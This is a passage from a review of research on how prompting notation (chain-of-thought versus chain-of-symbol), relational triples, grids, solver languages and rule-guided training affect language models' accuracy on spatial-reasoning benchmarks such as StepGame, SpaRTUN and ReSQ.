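Faulty demonstrations cannot easily explain the whole CoS lead, because Hu and colleagues ran three different sets in each notation. None of three scores with a standard deviation of s can be more than about 1.41s from their average. With both the letters and the sentences shuffled, CoT averaged 43.0 percent with a standard deviation of 4.4, so its best set scored at most about 49. CoS averaged 69.7 with a standard deviation of 5.1, so its worst set scored at least about 62. Every CoS set therefore beat every CoT set by at least 13 points. This rules out one unlucky set as the cause, but the CoT sets may all have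 had mistakes, or may all have put the whole stack first.

In the 2D version, the two prompts use the same five problems, but their contents differ in another way. The CoT rationales start from the target and trace upwards one link at a time: C is on B, D is on C, nothing is on D. The CoS rationales write out whole stacks, as in A//B//C//D, without listing the single links. CoS still had the higher average in all four 2D settings, so listing links first cannot fully explain its results. However, the CoS rationales again include information that the CoT ones leave out, this time the arrangement of the bricks that are not above the target. In two of the five problems, nothing is on top of the target, and the CoT rationale is a single sentence saying so. A model can imitate that sentence without looking for the bricks above its own target.

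### Changing the symbol

Hu and colleagues also tested whether the choice of symbol matters, using the 1D problems with both the letters and the sentences shuffled. Accuracy was about the same whichever symbol they put between the letters, though the comma gave the highest. When they used no symbol, accuracy fell sharply.

The comma's success weakens the idea that symbols work because they represent spatial relations neatly, since a comma doesn't suggest "on top of" and is common in ordinary sentences. It seems more likely that the comma just separates the bricks. Without it, the model may read several letters of a string such as EADFCB as one token, so that each brick no longer has its own. That would be an effect of notation, but any separator would produce it.

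The test did not include the most informative comparison for CoT, which is the same list written in words. "E is on A, A is on D, D is on F" has the same links in the same order as "E//A, A//D, D//F". If the worded list did as well as the symbols, the gain on 1D Brick World would come from listing the links.

### The same facts as triples

Relational triples come closer to changing only the notation, because they list the facts without deriving anything from them. Rajpal and colleagues had models answer StepGame questions from triples instead of the story. The table also includes a separate test in which they gave the models error-free triples or grids made from those triples. All figures are percentages.

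| Model | Story in words | Triples extracted by the model | Error-free triples | Error-free full grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 44.7 | 42.1 | 45.0 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.0 | 60.6 | 72.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.3 | 64.5 | not tested | not tested |

All three models did worse with their own triples than with the story. If the two scores count as separate samples, the drops range from 2.6 standard errors for Llama to 6.7 for Qwen, so chance is unlikely to explain them. GPT-5.1 did as well with triples as with words on stories of one or two relations. On stories of five relations it scored 57 percent with triples and 79 percent with words, and on stories of ten, 39 percent with triples and 58 percent with words.

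Extraction errors account for some of the loss. The extracted triples had F1 scores of 94 to 95, so a long chain often included a wrong or missing link. But GPT-5.1 answered 88.1 percent of the questions correctly when given pruned grids that a program drew from the same triples. The triples therefore contained enough information to answer far more than 64.5 percent correctly, and GPT-5.1 also lost accuracy by failing to combine them.

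The results with error-free triples support the same conclusion. Llama scored about the same with them as with the story, and Qwen scored five points higher, so even perfect translation helped little. Arranging the same facts in a grid raised Llama's score by another 44 points and Qwen's by 28. A grid adds content, because the program has already worked out each object's position, and that content helped far more than removing the extra words.

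The results on other benchmarks are less uniform. On the SpaRTUN questions that ask for every relation between two objects, Qwen3-32B improved from 48.8 to 62.4 percent with triples, a gain of more than four standard errors. Llama hardly changed, and GPT-5.1 fell from 63.7 to 55.2 percent. Qwen's gain may also come from what the triples contain. A SpaRTUN triple turns "inside and touching" into "tangential proper part", one of the labels the answer has to use. The extraction step also goes over each sentence again with the sentences before it, to settle which object a phrase refers to. A model working from the story has to do both itself. On ReSQ, where much depends on the loose wording, triples lowered GPT-5.1's score from 82.6 to 79.2 percent and Qwen's from 80.3 to 68.9.

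These experiments change what the model reads, while CoS changes what it writes and leaves the story in words. The experiments show that condensed facts are not easier for a model to combine, but not that writing condensed facts would hurt a model that still has the story in its context.

Chain of thought often lowers accuracy on questions about depth and position in pictures. *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (2026) tests 15 open models and six closed ones and finds that the content of the rationale causes the drop, rather than the extra tokens and formatting or weaker access to the image after a stretch of prose. In four out of five cases where chain of thought turned a correct answer into a wrong one, the model had written a false relation or drawn the wrong conclusion from its rationale.

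### When a solver has to read the notation

The best evidence that form matters comes from systems in which a model translates a problem into a formal language and a solver does the deduction. *Intermediate Languages Matter* (Beiser, Penz and Musliu, 2025) compares four such languages. Two are Pyke, a Python tool for if-then rules, and ASP, the language of the StepGame solvers. The other two are notations for first-order logic: the format used by NLTK, a Python toolkit for natural language processing, and a more conventional one that the paper calls FOL.

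They used seven models, eight styles of prompt for each language, and three sets of logic problems, none of them spatial. The sets are 500 ProntoQA problems about invented categories, such as "each tumpus is a wumpus", 600 problems from ProofWriter, and the 204 in FOLIO. A problem counts as solved only if the solver can run the translation and gets the right answer. The averages below cover only ProntoQA and ProofWriter, because Pyke and ASP cannot express many FOLIO problems.

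| Language | Average accuracy (%) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Pyke | 45.8 | 2.8 |
| ASP | 53.9 | 2.9 |
| NLTK | 60.4 | 2.9 |
| FOL | 65.3 | 2.5 |

The 19.5-point gap between Pyke and FOL is about five standard errors, but the languages differ in more than their symbols. ASP has two kinds of negation, one for "this is false" and one for "nothing shows that this is true", and the models often mixed them up and produced programs that would not run. A model writing ASP has to choose between the two, a decision that isn't in the story and that first-order logic doesn't require. The solvers also differ.

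Comparing NLTK with FOL is the fairest test of notation, because a parser converts FOL formulas into NLTK ones and the same prover solves both. FOL leads by 4.9 points in the table, or 1.3 standard errors, but the true gap may be smaller. Averaging the published results for the seven models reproduces the table's figures for Pyke and FOL, but gives 63.2 instead of 60.4 for NLTK and 51.1 instead of 53.9 for ASP. By these averages, FOL leads NLTK by 2.1 points. For six of the seven models, the gap was less than one standard error, and NLTK was ahead on two of those six. The exception was DeepSeek-8B, which averaged 33.2 percent with FOL and 15.8 percent with NLTK, a gap of 3.4 standard errors. A change of syntax alone can therefore greatly affect a particular model, though it made little difference to most.

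Beiser and colleagues suspect that the differences arise because a model's training data contains more of some languages than others. Advocates of chain of thought make the same argument for steps written as sentences.

An earlier version of the study, *Making LLMs Reason?* (Beiser and Penz, 2025), found a larger effect of notation, though not the effect its title refers to. It used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to compare Pyke and ASP, and varied how much help the example translation gave. The barest prompt replaced the predicate names, so that `brown(X) :- wumpus(X)` became `p2(X) :- p1(X)`. The other prompts kept the names, then also marked the formulas as code, and finally added comments that repeated information from the problem.

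| Example translation | Pyke, ProntoQA | ASP, ProntoQA | Pyke, ProofWriter | ASP, ProofWriter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names replaced by p1, p2 | 41.6 | 42.4 | 42.7 | 49.2 |
| Names kept | 75.4 | 70.4 | 47.3 | 54.8 |
| Marked as code | 93.8 | 81.2 | 55.2 | 53.8 |
| Comments added | 91.0 | 95.6 | 58.0 | 69.8 |

The maximum difference of 53.2 points in the abstract is between two scores for ASP, one with the names replaced and the other with comments added. At the same level of help, the scores for the two languages never differ by more than 12.6 points.

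Replacing meaningful names with ones such as p1 and p2 did not change the logic, but scores on ProntoQA fell by 34 points with Pyke and 28 with ASP. Even when the programs ran, only about half of the answers were correct, no better than guessing. On ProofWriter, scores fell by only five or six points. With arbitrary names, the model has to remember which word each name stands for throughout the translation, which is unnecessary when the names are meaningful.

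This may help explain the uneven record of CoS. 1D Brick World has only one relation, so the model has no other symbol to confuse with //, and the bricks keep their letters from the story. SpaRTUN needs many symbols, and no one has tested whether models confuse them the way GPT-4o-mini seems to have confused p1 and p2.

Notation also matters more with a solver than in a prompt, because a missing line break or misplaced bracket can stop a program from running, and the problem then counts as wrong. When a model writes S ↑ R for itself to read, no parser rejects a small error.

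### An experiment that would separate the two

To settle the question for spatial reasoning, an experiment has to vary the notation and the content independently. For the story in which R is to the right of Q, S is above R and T is to the left of S, the steps could look like this:

| Content of the steps | Words | Predicates | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts, in order | R is to the right of Q. S is above R. T is to the left of S. | Right(R, Q). Above(S, R). Left(T, S). | R > Q. S ↑ R. T < S. |
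| The same facts, with a running position | R is to the right of Q, so it is 1 across and 0 up from Q. S is above R, so it is 1 across and 1 up. T is to the left of S, so it is 0 across and 1 up. | Right(R, Q) ⇒ At(R, 1, 0). Above(S, R) ⇒ At(S, 1, 1). Left(T, S) ⇒ At(T, 0, 1). | R > Q: (1, 0). S ↑ R: (1, 1). T < S: (0, 1). |

If only the content of the steps matters, results will differ between the two rows but not between the columns. If notation matters, results will differ between the columns within each row. Symbols might also help only in the first row, where the model still has to combine the facts. Existing comparisons could not detect that.

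A program should write all six versions of each demonstration from one solved chain, because people easily introduce mistakes when they convert demonstrations by hand, as happened in those of Premsri and Kordjamshidi and of Hu and colleagues. The corrected StepGame questions would work if each one is about the two ends of the chain, so that a ten-relation story takes ten hops. Every prompt should state the benchmark's convention that all steps are the same length. Otherwise, the running positions would also teach the model that convention.

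The number of questions an experiment needs depends on how often exactly one of two prompts gives the right answer. If that happens on a share d of n questions, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about √(d / n). When GPT-5.1 answered from text and from a grid, exactly one answer was correct on 28 percent of questions. At that rate, an experiment would need about 2,400 questions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of three percentage points. At Llama's rate of 46 percent, it would need about 4,000. StepGame's test set is large enough, with 100,000 questions. Researchers would also need many random sets of demonstrations, perhaps ten for each prompt, and should publish the model's answer to each question.

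A baseline meant to have no steps may also contain them. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that in 16 of 20 published comparisons, the model could still write out its reasoning when asked for the answer alone. They forced direct answers by writing the first words of the answer for the model and cutting off its output after a few words. The most accurate of their 36 models gained 2.7 points from CoT over the answers it gave when only asked to answer directly, and 16.0 points over its forced answers. Hu and colleagues also found that their models wrote out steps without being told to, and did worse when asked to leave them out.

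Another test could separate a model's ability to write a notation from its ability to read it. *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* includes a comparison that keeps the model's own rationale fixed and removes its conclusion. In a similar test on StepGame, researchers would give a model a correct rationale in each of the six versions, without the final answer, and ask for that answer. If a model answers equally well from words and from symbols but does worse when it has to produce the symbols, its difficulty is in writing them.

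## How reliably can a description be turned into symbols?

Solvers, grid programs and models that answer from triples work without the original story, so they can rarely recover a fact that the translation missed or got wrong.

Researchers usually measure the translation by comparing the extracted triples with a correct list. Precision is the share of the extracted triples that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct triples that the model found. F1 combines the two:

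F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The story about Q, R, S and T has three correct triples: (R, right, Q), (S, above, R) and (T, left, S). If a model extracts only (R, right, Q) and (T, right, S), one of its two triples is correct, so its precision is 1/2. It has found one of the three correct triples, so its recall is 1/3, and its F1 is 0.4.

### Generated stories

Rajpal and colleagues measured F1 for both the triples and the grids that their program built from them. The grid score compares the relations visible in the grid with those in the story. Scores are given here as percentages.

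| Model | StepGame, triples | StepGame, grids | SpaRTUN, triples | SpaRTUN, grids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.7 | 87.9 | 77.5 | 73.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.3 | 89.7 | 80.3 | 72.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 95.0 | 86.7 | 87.5 | 78.4 |

When the program started from error-free triples, its grids scored 100 percent on StepGame, so all the loss there comes from extraction. Grids built from extracted triples probably score lower than the triples themselves because one missing triple cuts a chain in two, and the remaining triples don't determine where the second half belongs. On SpaRTUN, even grids built from error-free triples scored only 95.2 percent. They kept almost every stated relation, but putting each object in a cell also implied directions that the story doesn't determine.

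If we treat an F1 of 95 as a 95 percent chance of translating each link correctly, the chance of getting all ten links of a ten-relation story right is only 60 percent. The average question about such a story spans four links, and the chance of getting all four right is 81 percent, close to the 84 percent that GPT-5.1 scored on ten-relation stories with the pruned grid.

The accuracy of the triples also depends on how the model is asked for them. When Qwen3-32B extracted all the relations from a story at once, its F1 was 69.0 on StepGame and 60.0 on SpaRTUN. Extracting them sentence by sentence, with a second pass on SpaRTUN to settle what each phrase refers to, raised these scores to 94.3 and 80.3.

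Rajpal and colleagues also examined StepGame questions that a model got wrong first from the text and then from a grid. Nearly all of these questions had stories with a diagonal or clock-face relation. In those stories, they traced 16 of 19 errors to extraction for GPT-5.1, 13 of 20 for Qwen3-32B and 24 of 28 for Llama-3.1-70B. In the other cases, the model misread a correct grid. A language model assigned the causes, so the counts are approximate.

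### Descriptions that people wrote

Extraction is much harder from text written by people than from text generated by a program. Mirzaee and Kordjamshidi scored each extraction step of PistaQ, their system that uses a Prolog reasoner. The last column covers the photograph descriptions that ReSQ's questions are based on.

| Step | SpaRTUN | SpartQA-Human | ReSQ's source texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the phrases for objects and relations (F1) | 100.0 | 72.5 | 88.0 |
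| Join the phrases into triples (F1) | 99.2 | 60.2 | 71.2 |
| Choose the type of relation (F1) | 98.6 | 48.7 | 23.7 |
| Link mentions of the same object (accuracy) | 99.4 | 81.5 | no annotations |

Part of the gap comes from the training data. The extraction modules learned from roughly 12,000 annotated triples in SpaRTUN's stories, but only 176 in SpartQA-Human's stories and 761 in ReSQ's source texts. The scores for relation types also weight rare and common types equally, which lowers the scores when a type has few examples.

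PistaQ answered 47.2 percent of the ReSQ questions correctly, fewer than every other design in the same comparison and fewer than always giving the more common answer (50.2 percent). To find out why, Mirzaee and Kordjamshidi went through the first 25 test questions and judged that 18 needed common sense that the text does not supply. The existing hand-made annotations contained enough facts to answer only two of the other seven.

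When GPT-3.5 Turbo extracted the facts instead, the same reasoner answered all seven questions correctly. This suggests that a stronger language model can fix many extraction errors, but not the lack of common sense. If 7 in 25 is typical of ReSQ, a system with perfect extraction that guessed on the remaining questions would score about 64 percent. GPT-3.5 scored 67.1 percent with CoT in the same comparison.

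Premsri and Kordjamshidi cite PistaQ's score to explain why they left LR and CoS out of their ReSQ tests, but that score is weaker evidence against those prompts than against solvers. PistaQ needs usable triples for every story, whereas an LR prompt needs only a few handwritten demonstrations, and the model can still read the story.

Mirzaee and Kordjamshidi came closest to the missing test with a CoT prompt built around extracted triples. GPT-3.5 answered 382 of the 610 ReSQ questions correctly with this prompt and 409 with the CoT prompt based on plain text. The difference is about 1.6 standard errors if the two scores are treated as independent samples.

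The newer models that Rajpal and colleagues tested also did worse on ReSQ with triples. The table gives accuracy in percent, and its grid results are for the pruned version.

| Model | Text | Triples | Grid drawn by GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.6 | 57.5 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.6 | 71.0 | 80.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.2 | 73.6 | 82.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.3 | 68.9 | 85.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 82.6 | 79.2 | 84.6 |

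With triples, Qwen3-32B answered 70 fewer questions correctly, a drop of more than four standard errors. Yet it did better with grids than with the text, even though GPT-5.1 drew those grids from relations that the answering model had extracted. Perhaps the triples held most of the information but Qwen3-32B used them badly, or perhaps GPT-5.1 filled in missing facts as it drew.

One of the published grids fits the second explanation. The description mentions two beds and a picture on the wall above them. The grid also records that the picture is near the beds and that the walls are behind them, which the description doesn't state. Qwen3-32B gained nothing from its own grids, which also fits this explanation.

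### Where the translation goes wrong

Clock-face directions are hard to turn into symbols, even in generated stories. Rizvi and colleagues list relation labels only for 12, 3, 6 and 9 o'clock, which match above, right, below and left exactly, but StepGame also uses the hours in between. If a model translates "R is below E at 4 o'clock" as "below", it misses that R is also to the right of E. The correct label is "lower right".

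Such losses are hard to repair later. For the three larger models that Rajpal and colleagues tested, switching from text to a grid corrected 36 to 43 percent of the errors in which the model had reduced a diagonal answer to a single direction, compared with 81 to 84 percent of those in which it had combined several relations wrongly. A program can combine the relations, but it can't restore a direction that is missing from the triples.

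A description can make a relation clear but leave the object ambiguous. In one SpartQA-Human story, block A holds a big red square, a medium red square and a big red triangle. Premsri and Kordjamshidi use a shortened version without the triangle, so when it says "the big one" touches the right edge of the block, the phrase can only mean the big square. If the triangle were included, a translator would have to choose between two big objects, and a wrong choice would produce a well-formed triple about the wrong object.

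People also make mistakes when turning descriptions into symbols. Of the 29 SpartQA-Human questions that PistaQ got wrong with hand-annotated facts, Mirzaee and Kordjamshidi attributed 20 to missing or wrong annotations, six to errors in matching objects in the question with objects in the story, and three to the reasoner.

Quantifiers such as "all" and "any" don't fit into a triple, which relates one object to another. Take the question "Are all rectangles above a white triangle?" In first-order logic it becomes

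∀x (Rectangle(x) ⇒ ∃y (WhiteTriangle(y) ∧ Above(x, y))).

This formula allows a different triangle for each rectangle. If ∃y comes first, the same triangle has to be below all of them. English allows both readings, so the translator has to pick one. In this question's story, both readings give the answer "yes", because a white triangle in the lowest block is below all three rectangles.

A translation that leaves out an object can also lead to a wrong yes on an "all" question. If the extractor misses the only rectangle that is in the wrong place, the solver checks the others and answers yes.

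Some relations are not stated in the text. One ReSQ description mentions a bar, and then an "upper level with doors and a blue rail". The question is whether the door is above the bar, and the answer is yes. A system can't get this answer from extraction alone, however careful, because it also needs to know that an upper level is above the main one, which the description doesn't say.

Ordinary spatial words can be difficult even without such gaps. *Bridging Natural Language and ASP* (2025) presents a system that turns English logic puzzles into answer set programs but does not yet handle positional wording such as "behind".

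### Using the rules in training instead

Premsri and Kordjamshidi propose avoiding these problems by using logic only while training a model. When the model answers questions, it reads the story in ordinary words, so nobody has to translate it. The rules also don't need to cover every situation, because they only guide the training.

The method uses 79 rules about 15 relations, including converse, transitivity and containment rules like those in PistaQ. Training uses SpaRTUN, whose stories come with correct formal facts.

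For each training question, a program works forward from the facts to the answer and records the steps. In one example, a white object is above an orange one and a red object is above the white one. The question is whether the orange object is below the red one. The program makes these deductions:

- White is above orange, so orange is below white.
- Red is above white, so white is below red.
- Orange is below white and white is below red, so orange is below red.

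It then turns each fact into a question for the model, and the researchers call this set of questions a Q-Chain. The model's answers should be consistent with every deduction. If the model is confident that orange is below white and that white is below red, it should be confident that orange is below red.

Training needs a penalty that changes smoothly, so the researchers replace true and false with the model's probabilities. If A has probability a and B has probability b, "A and B" gets the value ab, and "A implies B" gets the smaller of 1 and b/a. Suppose the model gives the two premises of the last step probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and the conclusion 0.36. The premises together get 0.72, so the implication gets 0.36/0.72 = 0.5. Training penalizes the shortfall from 1, so there would be no penalty if the conclusion had a probability of 0.72 or more.

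The quantity that training minimizes is

L + λ₁h₁ + λ₂h₂ + … + λₖhₖ,

where L is the usual loss for wrong answers, each h measures how far the model violates one deduction, and each λ sets the weight of that violation. The researchers set every λ to 1.

The method was tested on two small models, BERT and Google's text-generating model Flan-T5. Every version in the table was trained first on SpaRTUN and then on the benchmark it was tested on. The figures are the number of correct answers.

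| Benchmark | BERT, no rules | BERT, rules | Flan-T5, no rules | Flan-T5, rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpartQA-Human, version 1 (of 143) | 80 | 85 | 71 | 80 |
| SpartQA-Human, version 2 (of 112) | 65 | 66 | 64 | 69 |
| ReSQ (of 610) | 373 | 374 | 380 | 393 |

Every comparison favours the rules, but the gains are small. Flan-T5 gained 13 questions on ReSQ, which is less than one standard error, and BERT gained one. On the ReSQ questions that need two hops, accuracy rose from 54.8 to 57.5 percent for Flan-T5 and to 58.9 percent for BERT. BERT did worse on the one-hop questions and on those without a hop count.

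On StepGame, the researchers tested only BERT. The next table shows accuracy in percent by the number of relations in the story.

| Relations | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 98.5 | 95.3 | 93.3 | 76.8 | 66.4 | 58.8 | 53.7 | 46.3 | 42.7 | 40.1 |
| Rules | 98.7 | 96.5 | 93.0 | 74.6 | 65.0 | 59.0 | 54.4 | 49.2 | 45.4 | 44.1 |

The rules raised scores by three to four points on stories of eight to ten relations and by less than a point on stories of six or seven, but lowered them by one to two points on stories of four or five. If the researchers used the full test set, with 10,000 questions of each length, sampling error is too small to explain the gains or the losses. But a second training run might give slightly different results. The Q-Chains also contain 56,987 yes/no questions, compared with 20,633 in the ordinary SpaRTUN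 training set, so part of the benefit may come from the extra questions.

Even with the rules, BERT got fewer than half of the ten-relation questions right, while GPT-3 with a solver got 88 percent. On ReSQ, GPT-3.5 answered 428 questions correctly from a few-shot prompt, 35 more than Flan-T5 did after training with the rules. Premsri and Kordjamshidi did not apply this training to models as large as the GPT models.

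An earlier design by Mirzaee and Kordjamshidi, SREQA, did better on ReSQ. It adds separate layers to BERT for representing objects and predicting the relations between them. During training, the Prolog reasoner works out every relation in a story from the annotated facts, and the model learns to predict them all. After training on SpaRTUN in this way and then on ReSQ, SREQA scored 69.5 percent, against 63.6 percent for a plain BERT trained on the same two sets. The gain is about 2.2 standard errors, though some of it may come from the extra layers.

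The method also depends on good annotations. When SREQA was trained on the incomplete annotations of ReSQ's source texts instead of those of SpaRTUN, it scored 53.2 percent. On SpartQA-Human's yes/no questions, the version trained on SpaRTUN scored 47.0 percent, slightly below plain BERT with the same extra training.

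## Which models gain from symbolic steps?

Training on spatial rules gave BERT and Flan-T5 only small gains. Prompting with symbols needs no training, but two studies differ on which models it helps. Hu and colleagues found that CoS helps once a model is large, while Rajpal and colleagues found the clearest benefit in the weakest model they tested.

### Llama-2 at three sizes

Hu and colleagues compared CoT and CoS on Brick World, box-moving and navigation tasks, using Meta's open Llama-2 models from 2023 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. CoS often failed to beat CoT with the two smaller models but was clearly ahead on all three tasks with the largest. Accuracy also rose more steeply with model size for CoS than for CoT, and the researchers suggest that the ability to understand abstract symbols may emerge as models grow.

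Three sizes of one model are weak evidence for that. Hu and colleagues are also inconsistent about it. They say in the abstract that they observed the ability, but in the limitations paragraph they say it would be interesting to test more sizes to see whether it exists.

The scoring could produce the same pattern without any new ability. A Brick World answer counts as correct only if the model gets the whole sequence right. If a model gets each brick right with probability p, and the bricks are independent, its accuracy on a four-brick answer is p⁴. Suppose CoS adds five percentage points to p for every model. A weak model that goes from 50 to 55 percent per brick gains only three points on whole answers, from 6 to 9 percent, while a strong one that goes from 90 to 95 percent gains 15, from 66 to 81 percent. A three-point lead is small enough that the choice of demonstrations can easily put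 CoT ahead. Precision and recall give partial credit, so plotting them against model size would show whether the jump is real.

### Six models on SpaRTUN

Rajpal and colleagues tested CoS on SpaRTUN only. The table gives accuracy in percent and orders the models by their accuracy when answering from the plain text. "All relations" questions ask for every relation between two objects. The scores for GPT-5.1 come from 565 questions and the others from 1,121.

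| Model | Questions | Text | Triples | CoS | Full grid | Pruned grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes/no | 58.5 | 58.2 | 68.1 | 59.1 | 57.8 |
| | All relations | 11.8 | 11.4 | 17.1 | 10.2 | 12.2 |
| | Overall | 37.3 | 36.9 | 44.9 | 36.8 | 37.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Yes/no | 75.5 | 74.8 | 75.4 | 76.3 | 76.3 |
| | All relations | 32.5 | 32.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 | 40.8 |
| | Overall | 55.8 | 55.3 | 59.6 | 60.2 | 60.1 |
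| Qwen3-8B | Yes/no | 74.2 | 72.2 | 85.8 | 71.7 | 75.0 |
| | All relations | 43.4 | 52.0 | 31.0 | 41.6 | 44.1 |
| | Overall | 60.2 | 63.0 | 60.8 | 58.0 | 60.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | Yes/no | 82.0 | 73.2 | 83.8 | 77.1 | 82.3 |
| | All relations | 44.7 | 56.7 | 39.8 | 59.0 | 61.8 |
| | Overall | 64.9 | 65.6 | 63.8 | 68.9 | 73.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes/no | 85.3 | 77.4 | 78.6 | 78.8 | 82.4 |
| | All relations | 48.8 | 62.4 | 43.9 | 69.8 | 70.4 |
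| | Overall | 68.9 | 70.7 | 62.8 | 74.8 | 77.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | Yes/no | 75.4 | 79.1 | 81.1 | 77.5 | 81.4 |
| | All relations | 63.7 | 55.2 | 59.4 | 56.0 | 60.2 |
| | Overall | 70.0 | 68.1 | 71.2 | 67.6 | 71.7 |

Given only the text, Llama-3.1-8B did little better on yes/no questions than the 54 percent it would score by always answering yes. CoS raised its overall score by 7.6 points, or 3.7 standard errors, and nothing else changed that score by as much as half a point.

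Rajpal and colleagues suggest that very weak models gain more from guided symbolic steps than from grids built from badly extracted relations. The StepGame results fit this: a pruned grid raised Llama-3.1-8B from 19.8 to only 33.3 percent, but raised Qwen3-8B, which is the same size, from 59.2 to 84.8. In a sample of Llama-3.1-8B's errors, the researchers traced every failure that remained with the grid to extraction. With a CoS prompt, the model can still read the story, so it can recover from a bad translation.

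Within each family, the benefit shrinks as the model grows. CoS raised the smaller Llama's score by 7.6 points and the larger one's by 3.8. It raised Qwen3-8B's score by less than a point, lowered Qwen3-14B's by about one, and lowered Qwen3-32B's by six, which is three standard errors. This trend is the reverse of the one Hu and colleagues found. GPT-5.1's gain of 1.2 points could be due to chance.

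Large gains and losses offset each other in the overall scores. With CoS, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the yes/no questions rose to 85.8 percent, the highest in the table, but its accuracy on the all-relations questions fell by 12 points. Both changes are more than four standard errors. Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-32B and GPT-5.1 also did worse on the all-relations questions, though GPT-5.1's loss could be chance. Both Llama models did better on them.

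The answer format may be part of the reason. An all-relations answer must contain exactly the right labels, so a model that has reasoned in symbols such as ∞↓ has to translate them back into "below" and "far", and one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. A yes/no question needs only a yes or no. Triples, which already use the benchmark's labels, raised the scores of all three Qwen models by 9 to 14 points on the all-relations questions and lowered them on the yes/no questions. The answer format would not explain why the Llama models gained on both.

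The models also fail for different reasons. Rajpal and colleagues measured how features of a SpaRTUN story relate to errors when models answer from the text. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B were less accurate when it was hard to tell which object a phrase referred to (a correlation of about −0.33 for each). For GPT-5.1, that correlation was −0.01, and accuracy fell mainly with the length of the chain (−0.21). A model has to work out which object a phrase refers to before it can write a symbol for it, so CoS can do little about errors of reference. But these correlations are weak, and Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B responded to CoS in opposite ways despite sharing this weakness.

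### Why the studies disagree

Hu and colleagues compare CoS with CoT, while Rajpal and colleagues compare it with answers from the text, with no instructions on how the model should write its steps. Both results can be true if a small model gains from almost any worked steps but gains slightly more from words. Premsri and Kordjamshidi's scores for Llama-3-8B on SpartQA-Human fit this pattern. The model got 158 of 255 questions correct with no rationale, 165 with CoS and 176 with CoT, but these differences are small enough to be chance.

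The difference in tasks makes the disagreement harder to explain. One-dimensional Brick World needs only one symbol, while SpaRTUN needs many. If small models are bad at learning symbols from examples, Llama-3.1-8B should have had more trouble on SpaRTUN than Llama-2 had on Brick World.

Training is a more likely explanation. Llama-3.1 came out a year after Llama-2, and parameter count is a poor guide to ability across generations and developers. Qwen3-8B beat Llama-3.1-70B from plain text on both SpaRTUN (60.2 against 55.8 percent) and StepGame (59.2 against 44.7). Training can also target this skill directly, as in symbol tuning, which Hu and colleagues mention. It replaces ordinary labels in training examples with arbitrary symbols so that the model learns better from demonstrations. A model with more of this training might be able to use a CoS prompt at a size where Llama-2 could not.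 This remains a guess, because no one has run CoT and CoS with the same prompts on old and new models of the same size.

A different kind of spatial test shows how much training can matter between models of the same size. *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (Kaesberg, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 500 puzzles that required drawing a path through a text grid while obeying rules, such as passing through every dot and separating stones of different colours. Qwen3-32B solved 10.6 percent of the puzzles, while a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 solved 5.2 percent. The researchers attribute the difference to how the models learned to reason, since Qwen3 practised on reasoning problems directly and the R1 version learned by imitating a larger model.

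### Models that reason without being asked

The case for CoT and CoS rests entirely on models that need prompting to write good intermediate steps. Reasoning models write long steps without prompting, so a prescribed notation may help them less or may interfere with their reasoning.

Rajpal and colleagues' Qwen3 results are the best evidence on this, because they ran the models in reasoning mode. Li and colleagues' search-and-coordinates prompt had helped Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-5.1, but on StepGame it lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 59.2 to 51.3 percent and Qwen3-14B's from 67.8 to 62.5 percent. Qwen3-32B's score stayed about the same. With 5,000 questions per model, the two drops are far too large to be chance.

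Qwen3 still gained from grids, in which a program had already combined the relations. On StepGame the pruned grid added between 16 and 26 points for all three sizes, and on SpaRTUN it added about eight for the two larger ones. Reasoning mode had therefore made the models less sensitive to instructions about how to write the combination down, without making them good at combining relations. GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, also did not benefit from drawing its own grid in Huang and colleagues' test.

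Only the Qwen models in this comparison ran in reasoning mode, so something else about Qwen3 could explain the difference. Users can switch Qwen3's reasoning off, so the same model could be tested both ways, but Rajpal and colleagues report results only with it on.

GPT-5.1 has the opposite problem, because it ran with reasoning turned off. Its drop on long chains, small gain from CoS and larger gain from grids were all measured when it had little room to think. With reasoning on, it might get most of the grid's benefit without one, or it might keep gaining from grids, as Qwen3 does.

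Kaesberg and colleagues found a similar split between weak and strong models when they changed the format of the task. Asking for one move at a time and offering only legal moves raised the weaker models' scores by up to 5.4 points, mainly because it removed formatting errors, but lowered the stronger models' scores by up to 5.6. GPT-OSS-120B, the best of the eight models, solved about 22 percent of the puzzles when it gave the whole path at once, 16 percent when it gave one move at a time, and 10 percent when it could also take moves back. The researchers think that deciding each move separately distracts strong models from the overall plan. CoS may have a similar effect on Qwen3-32B, though the puzzles test planning rather than notation.

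### How far reasoning models have got

Longer reasoning helps models on spatial tasks. Even when the models Kaesberg and colleagues tested solved puzzles one move at a time, they were three to five times as accurate with extended reasoning as without it. But people solved 98 percent of the same puzzles, and the models did not increase their effort enough on the harder ones.

Results on compass directions are similar. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions, Revisited* (2025) tests models on 5,760 questions. The four best were all reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, but none was completely reliable, and none fully handled changes in grammatical person or in how the person in the question was travelling. The o1 model used more reasoning tokens on directions such as north-east than on north or east. The researchers attribute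 this to north-east combining two directions, which is consistent with other models' difficulty with diagonals on StepGame. Reasoning also takes time. The median response time was 34 seconds for R1, 7 seconds for o1, and 0.9 seconds for GPT-4.5, which does not reason first.

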